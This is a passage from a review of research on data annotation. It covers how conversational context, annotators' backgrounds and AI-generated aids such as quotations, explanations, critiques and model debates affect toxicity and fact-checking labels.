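Context raised toxicity labels on Wikipedia and lowered them on Twitter and in news comments. *Graphically Speaking* (2025) notes the contrast between the Wikipedia and Twitter results. Xenos and colleagues describe their finding as consistent with the earlier Wikipedia study, although that study found more toxicity with context.

| | Wikipedia | News comments | Tweets |
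|---|---|---|---|
| Items labeled both ways | 250 | 10,000 | 8,018 |
| Toxic or abusive without context | 4.4% | 7.2% | 18% |
| Toxic or abusive with context | 6.4% | 1.2% | 10% |
| Yes-or-no labels that changed | 5.2% | 5.3% | 12% |
| Who labeled with context | A separate group | New annotators, years later | The same group, three months later |

The effect of context may depend on how many comments look insulting without it. If nearly all comments look harmless in isolation, context can do little except reveal hidden insults, whereas if many look insulting, the share labeled as insults has more room to fall. This could explain the contrast between Wikipedia and Twitter, but not the one between Wikipedia and the news comments, which started from similarly low shares.

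The style of the conversations is a more promising explanation. Friends on Twitter swear at each other without hostility, so annotators who see the thread often decide that a tweet that looked abusive is not. Wikipedia editors argue about articles under rules that require civility, so their insults are more likely to be sarcastic, and annotators can miss the sarcasm without seeing the parent comment. One Wikipedia example is the reply "Great argument!" to a comment that had called someone inherently stupid. This explanation fits the correlations with profanity on Twitter, but none of these teams tested it by labeling several kinds of conversation under the same procedure.

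Differences in procedure may also have contributed. The extra question about the parent comment could have led to more toxic labels on Wikipedia, and more lenient annotators could have led to fewer on the news comments. The evidence is strongest for an increase on Wikipedia, where the samples were large and random, and for a decrease on Twitter, where the guidelines and annotators stayed the same. The evidence for a decrease on the news comments is weaker. A team that adds context to its own annotation task therefore can't predict from these studies whether it will get more toxic labels or fewer.

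### Classifiers that read the context

If people need the conversation to judge some comments, a classifier should benefit from it too. Pavlopoulos and colleagues tested this on their larger Wikipedia dataset by training classifiers on labels made with or without context and giving some of them the parent comment as input. They evaluated all the classifiers on labels made with context, using the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a classifier scores a random toxic comment above a random non-toxic one.

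Neither training on labels made with context nor giving the models the parent comment helped consistently. A BERT model trained on labels made with context scored 73.5% whether or not it could read the parent. The same model scored slightly higher, 75.9%, when trained on labels made without context. The toxicity scorer Perspective improved from 79.3% to 81.9% when the researchers attached the parent's text to the comment, but the difference was not statistically significant.

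Pavlopoulos and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to the rarity of context-sensitive comments. If the parent comment changes 5% of the labels, a classifier without access to it can still get the other 95% right. A classifier that uses the parent comment and correctly labels half of the context-sensitive comments gains only 2.5 percentage points of accuracy. It also has few such comments to train on.

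This explanation is probably incomplete, because context-sensitive comments make up a much larger share of toxic comments than of comments overall. In the 250-comment dataset, nine of the 16 comments that were toxic with context had been non-toxic without it. Even if some of these nine were noise, a classifier that could use the parent comment should have had a clear advantage in recognizing toxic comments, and the rarity of toxic comments doesn't reduce that advantage when it is measured by area under the curve. The small amount of data seems at least as important. With 151 toxic comments split 60/20/20 into training, development and test data, the classifiers were trained on about 91 toxic comments and tested on about 30 at a time, so the tests would detect only a large improvement.

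Xenos and colleagues provide some evidence that rarity matters. They measured the error between Perspective's scores and the share of annotators who called a post toxic after seeing its parent. Adding the parent to Perspective's input made no visible difference across all 10,000 posts. It clearly reduced the error among posts whose sensitivity score was at least 0.2 in either direction. However, most of these posts received fewer toxic votes when annotators saw the parent, so the error would also have fallen if the extra text had merely diluted Perspective's scores.

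They also trained a BERT model to predict the sensitivity score from the post alone, and used it to pick 250 posts from the rest of the archive. These contained more sensitive posts than a random 250, and annotators more often said that the parent had helped them. Giving the model the parent did not improve its predictions, possibly because a reply such as "NO!!" is recognizably incomplete on its own. A project that can't show context for every item could use a model like this to choose which items to show it for.

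Other researchers have found larger gains. In *Assessing the impact of contextual information in hate speech detection*, Pérez, Luque and colleagues (2022) collected replies to tweets by five Argentine news outlets during the COVID-19 pandemic. Native speakers labeled a sample for hate speech against eight kinds of target, such as women, poor people or people with disabilities. The context was the outlet's tweet and the news article. The researchers left out replies to other users so that only the news could supply context.

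Access to this context raised the classifiers' macro F1 by 4.2 points for detecting hate speech and by 5.5 points for the more detailed task, which included identifying the target. (F1 combines the share of flagged items that are correct with the share of true cases that the classifier finds, and macro F1 averages it over the categories.) Pérez and colleagues had chosen articles likely to attract hateful replies. A short reply about "them" under such an article may be clear only to someone who knows the story, so their dataset may contain more context-sensitive items than a random sample would. That would fit the rarity explanation, though the experiment varied the context given to classifiers rather than to annotators.

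Alharthi, Alharthi and colleagues (2025) tested four classification models in *Context Matters* and also report substantial improvements from features of the parent tweet. By contrast, in *ConvAbuse* (2021), a dataset of abuse directed at conversational AI systems, two simple classifiers lost accuracy as the researchers added up to three earlier turns of the dialogue, possibly because the longer inputs contained too many rare words for the available training data. Context-sensitive labels are therefore useful for training only if the classifier can use the context and the dataset has enough cases where it matters.

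### People and language models given the same parent

Many teams now use language models as labelers. Yue and Vance used Civil Comments to test whether context affects these models as it affects people. They asked Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 the same four-level toxicity question that the original annotators had answered. The model labeled about 980,000 replies alone, then again with the parent comment and an instruction to rate only the reply.

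| | Toxic without the parent | Toxic with the parent |
|---|---|---|
| People (about 9,900 replies) | 7.2% | 1.2% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (all replies) | 22.4% | 30.9% |

Adding the parent comment made Haiku call more replies toxic, while people who saw it called fewer toxic. The two rows cover different sets of replies, but this makes little difference, because Haiku with the parent also called 30.4% of the smaller set toxic, about 25 times the share among people who had the same information. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a larger model, also called slightly more replies toxic with the parent (30.0%, up from 27.6%, on a sample).

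The increase for the language models is well established, since the same model labeled the same replies with and without context. The decrease for people is less certain because, as described above, different annotators supplied the labels with context. People labeling Wikipedia comments also labeled more of them toxic with context, so people and models may differ in direction only on news comments. The difference in level is more convincing, because a somewhat more lenient group of people would not explain a factor of 25.

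Yue and Vance also measured how toxicity seems to spread through a conversation. They divided the share of replies to toxic comments that were themselves toxic by the same share for replies to non-toxic comments. With human labels, this ratio rose from 2.48 when annotators didn't see the parent comment to 3.36 when they did. With Haiku's labels it fell from 1.46 to 1.24, and it also fell with labels from two open models, Qwen and Gemma. A researcher studying whether insults provoke more insults would therefore find a stronger effect if people labeled the replies in context, and a weaker one if the models did. The human result is less certain than it looks, because people labeled only about 120 replies toxic when they saw the parent.

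Part of the models' decline seems to be a contrast effect, in which they rate a rude reply as milder when it follows another rude comment. With the parent comment included, Haiku flagged 73% of toxic replies to civil comments and 69% of toxic replies to toxic ones. Without the parent, it flagged 65% and 68%, respectively.

The models also tend to mistake direct address for hostility. Among comments that people had judged non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12% of those without the word "you" or a related form, and 51% of those with four or more. A single human annotator flagged 6% and 10%. Haiku still made these errors when it saw the parent comment, which should make clear that "you" is the person the writer is answering. Where both the reply and its parent addressed someone, Haiku wrongly flagged 36% of direct replies to a thread's opening comment and 50% of replies five or more levels down. Rewriting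 both comments in the third person reduced these shares to 30% and 41%, so the pronouns explain only part of the problem. Yue and Vance suggest that the models also respond to something else in an exchange of replies, but did not identify it.

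## Annotators' backgrounds and information about the author

Annotators who can read a whole conversation may still not know who wrote a comment. Some Black Americans greet friends with a reclaimed slur that would be an insult from a white stranger. An annotator who sees only the words has to guess whether the slur is a greeting or an insult, and the guess may depend on the annotator's own background and beliefs.

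There is much less research on whether a briefing reduces or merely redirects the variation in labels between annotators of different backgrounds than on how large that variation is.

### Toxicity labels for African American English

African American English (AAE) is a variety of English common among, but not unique to, Black Americans. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined how annotators had labeled AAE tweets in two datasets, the Davidson corpus and a larger one by Founta and colleagues. They used each tweet's words to estimate the probability that it was in AAE. This probability correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the Davidson corpus and at 0.35 with "abusive" in the Founta corpus.

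Models trained on these labels made more mistakes on AAE. A classifier trained on the Davidson corpus flagged 46.3% of the AAE tweets that annotators had not labeled offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in English associated with white users. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets, and all the classifiers tended to label AAE tweets abusive more often than tweets in Standard American English.

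The correlations don't prove that annotators misjudged AAE. Davidson and colleagues built their corpus by searching Twitter for terms from an online hate speech list, so its AAE tweets may contain more of those terms than AAE tweets usually do. Sap and colleagues also assumed, without testing, that the average tweet is equally toxic in every dialect. An experiment that gives annotators different information about the same tweets avoids both problems.

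### Telling annotators the dialect or the author's likely race

Sap and colleagues ran such an experiment with 1,351 tweets from the two datasets. Mechanical Turk workers said whether each tweet seemed offensive to them, and whether it could seem offensive to anyone. A control group of 110 people saw only the tweet. Another 143 people also saw the dialect an AI system had predicted for the tweet, such as African American English. A third group of 81 read that the author was likely Black. Each tweet received labels from five people in each group.

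| Answers about AAE tweets | Tweet only | With dialect | With likely race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive to anyone: yes | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Offensive to anyone: maybe | 25.1% | 22.7% | 28.4% |
| Offensive to you: yes | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |
| Offensive to you: maybe | 12.5% | 12.8% | 15.0% |

Both prompts clearly lowered annotators' ratings of offensiveness to anyone, but only the race prompt detectably lowered their ratings of offensiveness to themselves. The dialect prompt may therefore have changed what annotators expected to offend other people more than it changed their own reactions.

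Much of the perceived offensiveness remained even with the race prompt. Annotators answered "no" to whether an AAE tweet could offend anyone only 41.4% of the time, up from 32.3% without the prompt. The remaining offensiveness isn't necessarily bias, because the researchers deliberately included tweets from the toxic categories, and some were presumably hostile in any dialect. They did not collect separate labels from AAE speakers, so we can't tell whether 30.1% is too high or too low.

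*Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) makes the stronger assumption that abusive labels on AAE comments are wrong, because annotators don't give them when they know the dialect and the author's race. But annotators who had this information still said that nearly a third of the AAE tweets could offend someone.

### Corrected misunderstanding or response to the prompt

Besides information about the author, both prompts included the rule that certain words are usually less toxic when members of a minority use them, and gave a reclaimed slur and the suffix "-ass" as examples that are harmless in AAE. The race prompt also came with labeled examples, including two tweets by Black authors that contained such words and were labeled not toxic. An annotator who then answered "no" may have understood the tweet better, or may only have followed the rule.

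Sap and colleagues acknowledge that annotators may also have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. About three quarters of the annotators were white, and people who read that the author is likely Black can see that the study concerns race. The drop in personal offense under the race prompt doesn't rule out this explanation, since people can adjust that answer too.

Knowing which tweets' labels changed would help explain why the prompt had an effect. If annotators had learned what particular words mean, labels should change mainly on tweets with those words, and an AAE tweet that threatens someone should keep its label. If the prompt made annotators more lenient toward AAE tweets in general, they should also rate threats as less offensive. Sap and colleagues report only the combined result for AAE tweets. A further test could give annotators the dialect without the rule, the rule without the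 dialect, or a dialect label chosen at random.

Knowing the author's race might also make some annotators harsher. The survey *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) warns that such prompts can strengthen annotators' implicit biases instead of suppressing them. For example, someone who associates Black men with aggression may find an ambiguous joke more threatening after learning that a Black man wrote it. The average fell in this experiment, but some annotators may still have become harsher.

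*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) concludes from the experiment that part of the problem lies in annotation rather than in the text. This is reasonable because the tweets were the same in all three conditions, but the experiment doesn't show which set of labels was more valid.

### Annotators' beliefs and identity

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, the toxicity study mentioned in the first section, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) recruited 641 people in the United States with a range of races and political views to rate 15 posts. Five posts were anti-Black, five were harmless and written in African American English, and five contained swear words but insulted nobody. Participants rated how offensive and how racist they found each post, without being given a definition. They then answered questions about their beliefs, including a standard scale that measures denial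 of racial inequality and resentment towards minorities.

The table shows correlations with each person's average rating. A dash means that the researchers found no clear association.

| Annotator characteristic | Anti-Black posts rated racist | AAE posts rated racist | Vulgar posts rated offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.57 | 0.09 | – |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.53 | – | – |
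| Conservative politics | −0.44 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Traditional values | −0.24 | – | 0.25 |

Conservative annotators rated the anti-Black posts as less racist but the vulgar posts as more offensive. So annotators' strictness depends on the kind of text, and recruiting more people from one political group could lower toxicity labels for one kind while raising them for another.

Racist beliefs are much more weakly associated with ratings of AAE posts than with ratings of anti-Black posts. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* reports both results without their sizes, which makes them look equally important. The correlation between conservative politics and racism ratings of AAE posts narrowly missed statistical significance. But in a second study, in which 173 people rated 571 posts, conservatives did rate the AAE posts as significantly more offensive and more racist.

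Neither study found a detectable difference between Black and white annotators in how offensive they found AAE posts. The researchers had expected a difference, and the result is some evidence against the idea that AAE posts are labeled toxic because white annotators are unfamiliar with AAE. However, the AAE posts in the first study contained no vulgar words, so they left out the expressions that the 2019 prompts explained. Only about 80 of the 641 participants were Black, so the study could also have missed a small difference.

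*The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (Sang and Stanton, 2021) reports that labels were associated with age and personality among 170 annotators. The survey used one hateful post and one neutral post, so it can't show whether the same people would differ in the same way on other hate speech.

### How much of the variation backgrounds explain

Annotators' racist beliefs predicted their ratings of anti-Black posts much better than their gender or race did. Racist beliefs account for 33% of the variation in racism ratings, politics for 19% and gender for about 3%. Race accounts for about 1% of the variation in offensiveness ratings of the same posts. These shares are squared correlations, with those for gender and race calculated from the reported group differences. They can't be added together, because people's beliefs and politics are related.

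Even these shares are too high for individual labels, because they describe differences between people's averages over five posts, while a single label also depends on the post and on how the annotator happens to read it. The researchers also chose posts on which they expected beliefs to matter, so the share would probably be even smaller with ordinary posts.

Labels can also vary more between individuals than between large groups. *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues, 2023) cites a study by Salminen and colleagues in which workers from 50 countries rated how hateful comments were. Average ratings differed between countries, but ratings differed more between individuals.

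A group average is a poor guide to one person's view. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, women's average racism ratings of the anti-Black posts were 0.34 standard deviations above men's. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen woman will give a higher average rating than a randomly chosen man about 60% of the time (calculated here), compared with 50% if there were no difference. A team that hires one woman to represent women's views will often get a view more typical of men.

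Researchers can study such differences in large datasets that record who gave each label. One is the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, which has 135,556 entries according to *Diagnosing Hate Speech Classification* (2024). *Variationist* (2024) used it to compare annotators by sexual orientation. The word "gay" was more strongly associated with a hateful label among straight annotators than among bisexual or gay ones. Some straight annotators may have treated the word itself as evidence of hate, but the analysis doesn't test this. It also describes a tendency across many labels rather than how any particular annotator decides.

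Members of a targeted group sometimes find less hate in posts about that group than outsiders do. *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (2024) compared the labels that members and outsiders gave to the same posts. The labels differed significantly for 16 of 29 demographic attributes. Members saw more hate than outsiders for ten of those attributes and less for the other six. Hiring members of a targeted group may add knowledge that others lack, but a team can't predict from membership alone whether the labels will become stricter.

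### Misogyny tagging in two phases

Hettiachchi and colleagues also ran an experiment on misogynistic hate speech that could show whether group differences change with the task. In Phase 1, each of 109 US workers labeled 15 tweets as hate speech or not. In Phase 2, the same workers each labeled 15 different tweets as either "not hate speech" or one of five kinds of hate speech, such as threats or sexualized abuse.

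| Share of tweets tagged as hate speech | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning workers | 28.9% | 45.4% |
| Right-leaning workers | 41.5% | 68.1% |
| Difference | 12.6 points | 22.7 points |

Women tagged more tweets than men in Phase 1 (42.4% vs. 31.4%), but there was no significant gender difference in Phase 2. In contrast, political leaning accounted for more of the variation between workers in Phase 2 than in Phase 1 (about 14% vs. 8%, calculated here from the reported rank tests).

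Right-leaning workers tagged more tweets as hate speech, and one possible reason is benevolent sexism, which includes the belief that women need protection. Workers who scored higher on benevolent sexism tagged more tweets in both phases. They also agreed less with the labels that the research team had settled on with a legal expert.

The results don't show that guidelines removed the gender gap. Hettiachchi and colleagues write in their discussion that Phase 1 lacked specific guidelines and examples, but in describing their method they write that workers read a description and two examples for each available category before each phase. It's therefore unclear how much the guidance changed in Phase 2, and the answer choices changed too. All workers also did the phases in the same order, with different tweets in each, so practice, fatigue or the tweets may have affected the results.

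The researchers also did not test whether either gap had changed. A gender gap can be significant in one phase and not in the next even if the true difference stayed the same. The political gap grew by 10 points, but this increase has a standard error of roughly 5 to 7 points (calculated here), depending on how consistent each worker was across the phases, so it could be due to chance.

The new answer choices seem to have made workers label more tweets as hateful, whatever the expert label. The share of "hate" answers rose from 50% to 75% for tweets with a hateful expert label, and from 28% to 50% for the others (both calculated from the paper's counts). Five of the six choices in Phase 2 meant hate speech, so someone clicking at random would choose hate 83% of the time, compared with 50% in Phase 1. If some political groups had more careless workers than others, this alone could widen the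 gap, although the researchers had excluded nine people who failed attention checks.

Measuring two kinds of accuracy separately would help explain such gaps. Sensitivity is the share of hateful tweets an annotator tags, and specificity is the share of harmless tweets the annotator leaves untagged. A group that finds misogyny hard to recognize has low sensitivity, while a group that tags too readily has low specificity. *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing* (2021) found that groups defined by gender, age or language usually differed on these measures. Hettiachchi and colleagues report only overall accuracy for each political group. It fell from 62.6% to 53.6% among right-leaning workers and barely changed among left-leaning ones (70.3% and 68.7%).

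### Whether guidelines remove differences between groups

To test whether guidelines remove the effects of annotators' backgrounds, researchers would randomly give people from each group either no guidelines or detailed ones, then compare the gap between the groups' labels under the two conditions. A search found few experiments that vary both instructions and annotators' backgrounds, and none that includes a condition without guidelines.

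There are reasons to expect guidelines to reduce differences between groups of annotators. In the experiment with detailed hate speech guidelines, annotators agreed too closely for any groups among them to differ much. Hettiachchi and colleagues also interviewed nine other workers, most of whom put the instructions above their own values, partly because clients on Mechanical Turk can refuse to pay for work they don't like.

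The experiment by Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues on recognizing arguments is the closest to the required test. The differences between the political and gender groups varied widely with the guideline, so the choice of guideline can reduce or increase the effect of background. Conservative men disagreed most with the other groups. But everyone received a guideline, so the experiment doesn't show how much the groups would have differed without one.

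Wessel and colleagues (2026) found only small effects of background in their experiment on media bias. After accounting for the definitions, they found that political orientation and attitudes towards gender had effects of at most 0.10 points on the six-point rating scale. They don't state whether this limit applies to the whole political scale or to each of its seven steps. If it applies to each step, very liberal and very conservative people could still differ by up to 0.7 points, close to the largest effect of the definitions (0.84 points). The experiment also had no group without a definition, so the small effects may come from the topic rather than the definitions.

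The Twitter datasets discussed above are a reason not to rely on detailed definitions in general. *Annotators with Attitudes* notes that both the Davidson and the Founta annotators had received such definitions, yet their labels were still associated with AAE. Guidelines may do little about a difference they don't mention. Khurana and colleagues found no rule about the speaker in any of the datasets they reviewed, and without one, annotators have to decide for themselves whether it matters who used a slur.

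Instructions can also make labels more uniform by asking annotators for something other than their own judgment. Hettiachchi and colleagues describe an experiment by Hube, Fetahu and Gadiraju in which workers labeled statements about controversial topics more consistently when they had to answer as they thought most other workers would. This instruction reduces the influence of unusual opinions, but if most workers share a bias, it may also lead the others to reproduce it.

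Measuring a change in the gap between two groups of annotators takes four times as many people as measuring the gap itself equally precisely. With the same total number of people, split evenly, the standard error of the change is twice that of the gap.

Most existing datasets can't easily fill this need because they don't record enough about their annotators. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025) found that 78 hate speech datasets, more than half of those it reviewed, report no annotator demographics. Only 33 report gender and only 3 report political leaning, although *Annotators with Attitudes* found that politics predicted ratings of anti-Black posts much better than gender did. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) found that argument quality datasets rarely record political views either.

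## Evidence and model critiques for judging factual accuracy

An annotator's background also affects which statements they can check. Someone who isn't a pharmacist can't easily tell whether a chatbot has given the right dose of a drug, and has little time to find out if they are paid per item. They still have to give a label, and may base it on how fluent, confident or long the answer is. To prevent this, dataset creators can give annotators an aid, such as quotations from sources, an explanation written by a language model, or a critique that lists possible faults. Aids often make labels more accurate, but annotators tend to repeat an aid's mistakes.

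### Confident answers and missed errors

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether an answer's tone affects how many errors crowdworkers notice when they annotate it. Five language models summarized news articles, described products and answered how-to questions. Some prompts told the models to sound authoritative or cautious, but the annotators didn't see this instruction. The annotators marked whether each response contained a factual error, and the researchers carefully checked a subset.

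| Instruction to the model | Responses with errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the authoritative responses, where the researchers found the most. The cautious responses probably contained fewer errors because they were shorter and made fewer claims. (The table leaves out responses in which the model refused to answer.)

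The crowdworkers had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, so such instructions are not enough. Rules that rank truthfulness above helpfulness have the same limitation, because annotators can apply them only if they recognize false statements.

The researchers' figures are uncertain because they checked only 300 responses, about 60 in each of five styles, and knew what they were testing. The difference between 20.3% and 24.6% amounts to two or three responses. The gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is much too large to be chance, but aggregation may have widened it. In an earlier experiment with a similar setup, Hosking and colleagues stored the most common of four answers, which discards an error that only one annotator noticed.

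Factual errors also had little influence on ratings of overall quality. In that earlier experiment, one group of annotators marked ten kinds of error and another rated the same responses from 1 to 5. Refusals lowered the ratings most, while factual errors lowered them much less. In the later experiment, quality ratings correlated at 0.68 with how assertive other annotators found the response, although this doesn't show which caused the other. Annotators also preferred longer responses, up to the point where the responses became repetitive.

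When annotators used a checklist to look for specific errors before rating quality, their ratings correlated more strongly with almost every kind of error. The checklist makes annotators give more weight to the errors they notice, but it doesn't help them recognize a false claim about a subject they don't know.

### Quotations from sources

Quotations are meant to give annotators something to compare with a claim, so that they don't have to guess whether it is accurate. In the most detailed recent test, *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind collected 1,918 sentences from the chatbot Gemini's answers to real users. Trained fact-checkers had labeled each sentence accurate or inaccurate. The researchers also built an AI fact-checker that searches the web, selects word-for-word quotations, explains whether each claim is right, and gives a verdict.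 They ran it up to 50 times per sentence and used the share of runs with the same verdict as its confidence.

The AI fact-checker was right about 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual crowdworkers. The researchers then focused on 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, because people might still do better on these. The AI was right about only 60.5% of them. Ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each, judged these sentences. One group had no help from the AI but could search the web, and each of the others saw different parts of the AI's output. The table shows how often individual annotators were right in three of the groups.

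| Annotators saw | All 280 sentences | AI verdict right | AI verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

(The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row.)

Only the group that saw search results and quotations, without the AI's conclusions, did detectably better than the group with no aid. They were right more often than the unaided group when the AI's verdict was right, and no less often when it was wrong. Jain and colleagues suggest that a quotation can be useful even when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from it. Search results without selected quotations made no detectable difference (68.7%).

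The benefit of quotations is less certain than its p value of 0.023 suggests, because the researchers compared nine aids with the unaided group. If none of the aids had any effect, at least one of nine independent comparisons would give a p value this low about 19% of the time (1 − 0.977⁹). In a later round, when many annotators had practiced the task, unaided accuracy on all 1,918 sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% and quotations had no detectable benefit, so they may mainly help newcomers. In that round, showing the AI's full output, with verdicts and confidence, made the practiced annotators less accurate than having no aid.

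Practice may also account for part of the gain in the paper's headline result. Jain and colleagues used the AI's verdicts on sentences where it was confident and, for the rest, majority votes from annotators who saw quotations. The combined labels were 91.3% accurate, compared with 89.3% when the votes came from unaided annotators in the first round. But the annotators who saw quotations could have taken part before, and combining the AI's verdicts with unaided votes from the last round gave 90.3% accuracy.

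### Supported claims and true claims

A quotation can support a false claim. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a model trained to give a quotation with every answer. Annotators judged whether each answer was plausible, meaning a reasonable reply to the question, and whether it was supported, meaning the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. They gave both labels to 80% of answers to factual questions and 67% of answers to questions that asked for an explanation.

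Suppose the answer is that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, and the quotation comes from a travel site that repeats this myth. The instructions told annotators to mark an answer as unsupported if they happened to know it was false. An annotator who knows about the myth will reject the answer, while one who doesn't may accept it. Without this exception, the label would only record whether the quotation implies the answer. Annotators would probably agree more, but they would have to mark the myth as supported even when they knew it was false.

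A model that chooses its own quotations can leave out the paragraph that contradicts them. Menick and colleagues found that GopherCite sometimes selected misleading evidence even from authoritative sources, and warned that supported claims are not always true. Their system also used search results without checking whether the sites were reliable. Jain and colleagues trained their fact-checker to look for evidence on both sides and showed annotators its search results along with the selected quotations. The search results make one-sided selection easier to notice, but reading them takes extra time.

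### Model-written explanations and over-reliance

An explanation saves annotators from reading the sources, because a language model has already drawn a conclusion from them. The usual problem is over-reliance, where annotators trust the explanation when it is wrong and do worse than they would have alone. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, this happened to annotators who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts.

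Telling annotators how confident the AI was did not prevent this. Annotators who saw only a verdict and a confidence score also did detectably worse on sentences the AI got wrong, even though its confidence never exceeded 62% across the 280 sentences and the instructions warned that it could be mistaken.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) used a newer model and a wider range of questions, including some about science, long texts and possible deception. Annotators saw the two answers that GPT-5-mini rated most likely, each with a short explanation. On 122 questions where the model had low confidence, this raised human accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. GPT-5-mini alone scored 37.7%, a difference of less than one question from the aided annotators.

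Annotators improved by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model got right and by 5.3 points on those it got wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. Xu and colleagues interpret this as over-reliance, but the evidence is weaker than in the fact-checking experiment, because annotators did not get worse when the model was wrong. An aid that contains the correct answer should also help more than one that doesn't, even if people use both sensibly. The researchers' qualitative analysis is more direct evidence. Participants tended to settle on the model's first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was correct. Wrong suggestions did the most harm on tedious tasks, where people used them to avoid checking.

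An older experiment compares explanations with the passages they are based on. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) divided 80 crowdworkers into five groups and had each person judge 20 claims about facts on Wikipedia. The claims were hard to judge because they came from a game in which people tried to fool others. One group saw only the claim, and a second also saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs retrieved by a search system. A third saw the claim with an explanation that GPT-3.5 had written from those paragraphs. The fourth saw both the paragraphs and the explanation, and the fifth saw two explanations, one for the claim and one against it.

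| Annotators saw | Accuracy when the explanation was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Ten paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| An explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Ten paragraphs and an explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |

("Right" and "wrong" refer to the single explanation for each claim, including for groups that did not see it.)

This difference does not show in overall accuracy. People with the paragraphs were right 73% of the time and people with an explanation 74%, both well above the 59% for people who saw only the claim. The explanation was right about 78% of the claims, so annotators who saw it would have done slightly better by always copying its verdict. When it was wrong, they did much worse than chance. Adding the paragraphs to the explanation did not detectably improve accuracy in these cases.

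Explanations save time. Annotators took about one minute per claim with an explanation and two and a half with the paragraphs, so a project could collect roughly 59 labels an hour instead of 24. Using the saved time to ask more people about each claim might correct individual mistakes, but it works poorly when the mistakes come from the explanation, since everyone reads the same one.

Each group had only 16 people, and each person saw only four or five claims with a wrong explanation, so the exact percentages are uncertain. GPT-3.5 also made more mistakes than current models would. However, Jain and colleagues found the same pattern with a better fact-checker, so over-reliance isn't specific to GPT-3.5. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, people most often noticed that an explanation was wrong because it contradicted itself. If newer models contradict themselves less often, annotators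 will have fewer wrong explanations to reject but also fewer signs that one is wrong, which could make over-reliance harder to avoid.

### Critiques of summaries and code

A critique lists faults in a response to help annotators notice problems they would otherwise miss, such as a changed date in a summary or a rare input that crashes a program. Annotators can then check one point instead of searching the whole text. But a critique can omit a real fault, which may make annotators think there isn't one, or list a fault that doesn't exist.

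In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to write critiques of summaries. The critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, including flaws that other people had deliberately put into misleading summaries. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques. But the measurements suggest that even large models may detect problems that they don't mention in a critique, so annotators shouldn't treat a short critique as proof of a good summary.

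*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) studied critiques of computer code. OpenAI's models found more bugs than contractors paid to review code, but also reported bugs that did not exist. Contractors working with a model found about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones, so they helped mainly by rejecting false criticism.

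The value of a critique depends on the reviewer's ability to reject false criticism. In an invented example, 20 of 100 programs contain a bug. An unaided reviewer finds 8 of the bugs and wrongly reports a bug in 2 working programs, so 14 labels are wrong. A model finds 16 of the bugs but also reports bugs in 16 working programs. If the reviewer accepts all the model's reports, 20 labels are wrong, even though the model found twice as many bugs. If the reviewer rejects 12 of the 16 false reports and keeps all the correct ones, only 8 labels are wrong.

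For preference labels, invented faults matter most when they affect only one of the two responses. If a model's critique includes a nonexistent bug in the better program and omits a real one in the worse program, an annotator who can't test either program will probably choose the worse one.

For code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the models' critiques to human critiques in 63% of cases. This is weaker evidence of quality than the number of bugs found, since people may also prefer a critique for its confident tone. McAleese and colleagues also report that the models found errors in hundreds of ChatGPT training examples that annotators had rated "flawless". Both critique experiments used models that are now well behind the best available, so they don't show how often a current model would invent faults.

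### Debate between models

In a debate, two models defend opposite answers and criticize each other's arguments. Annotators see both critiques, which should reduce over-reliance because there is no single verdict to accept.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debates about little-known scientific and technological developments. Non-experts chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of at most 100 words. The share of correct choices rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). When a single copy argued for one of the statements and answered questions, accuracy did not improve (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

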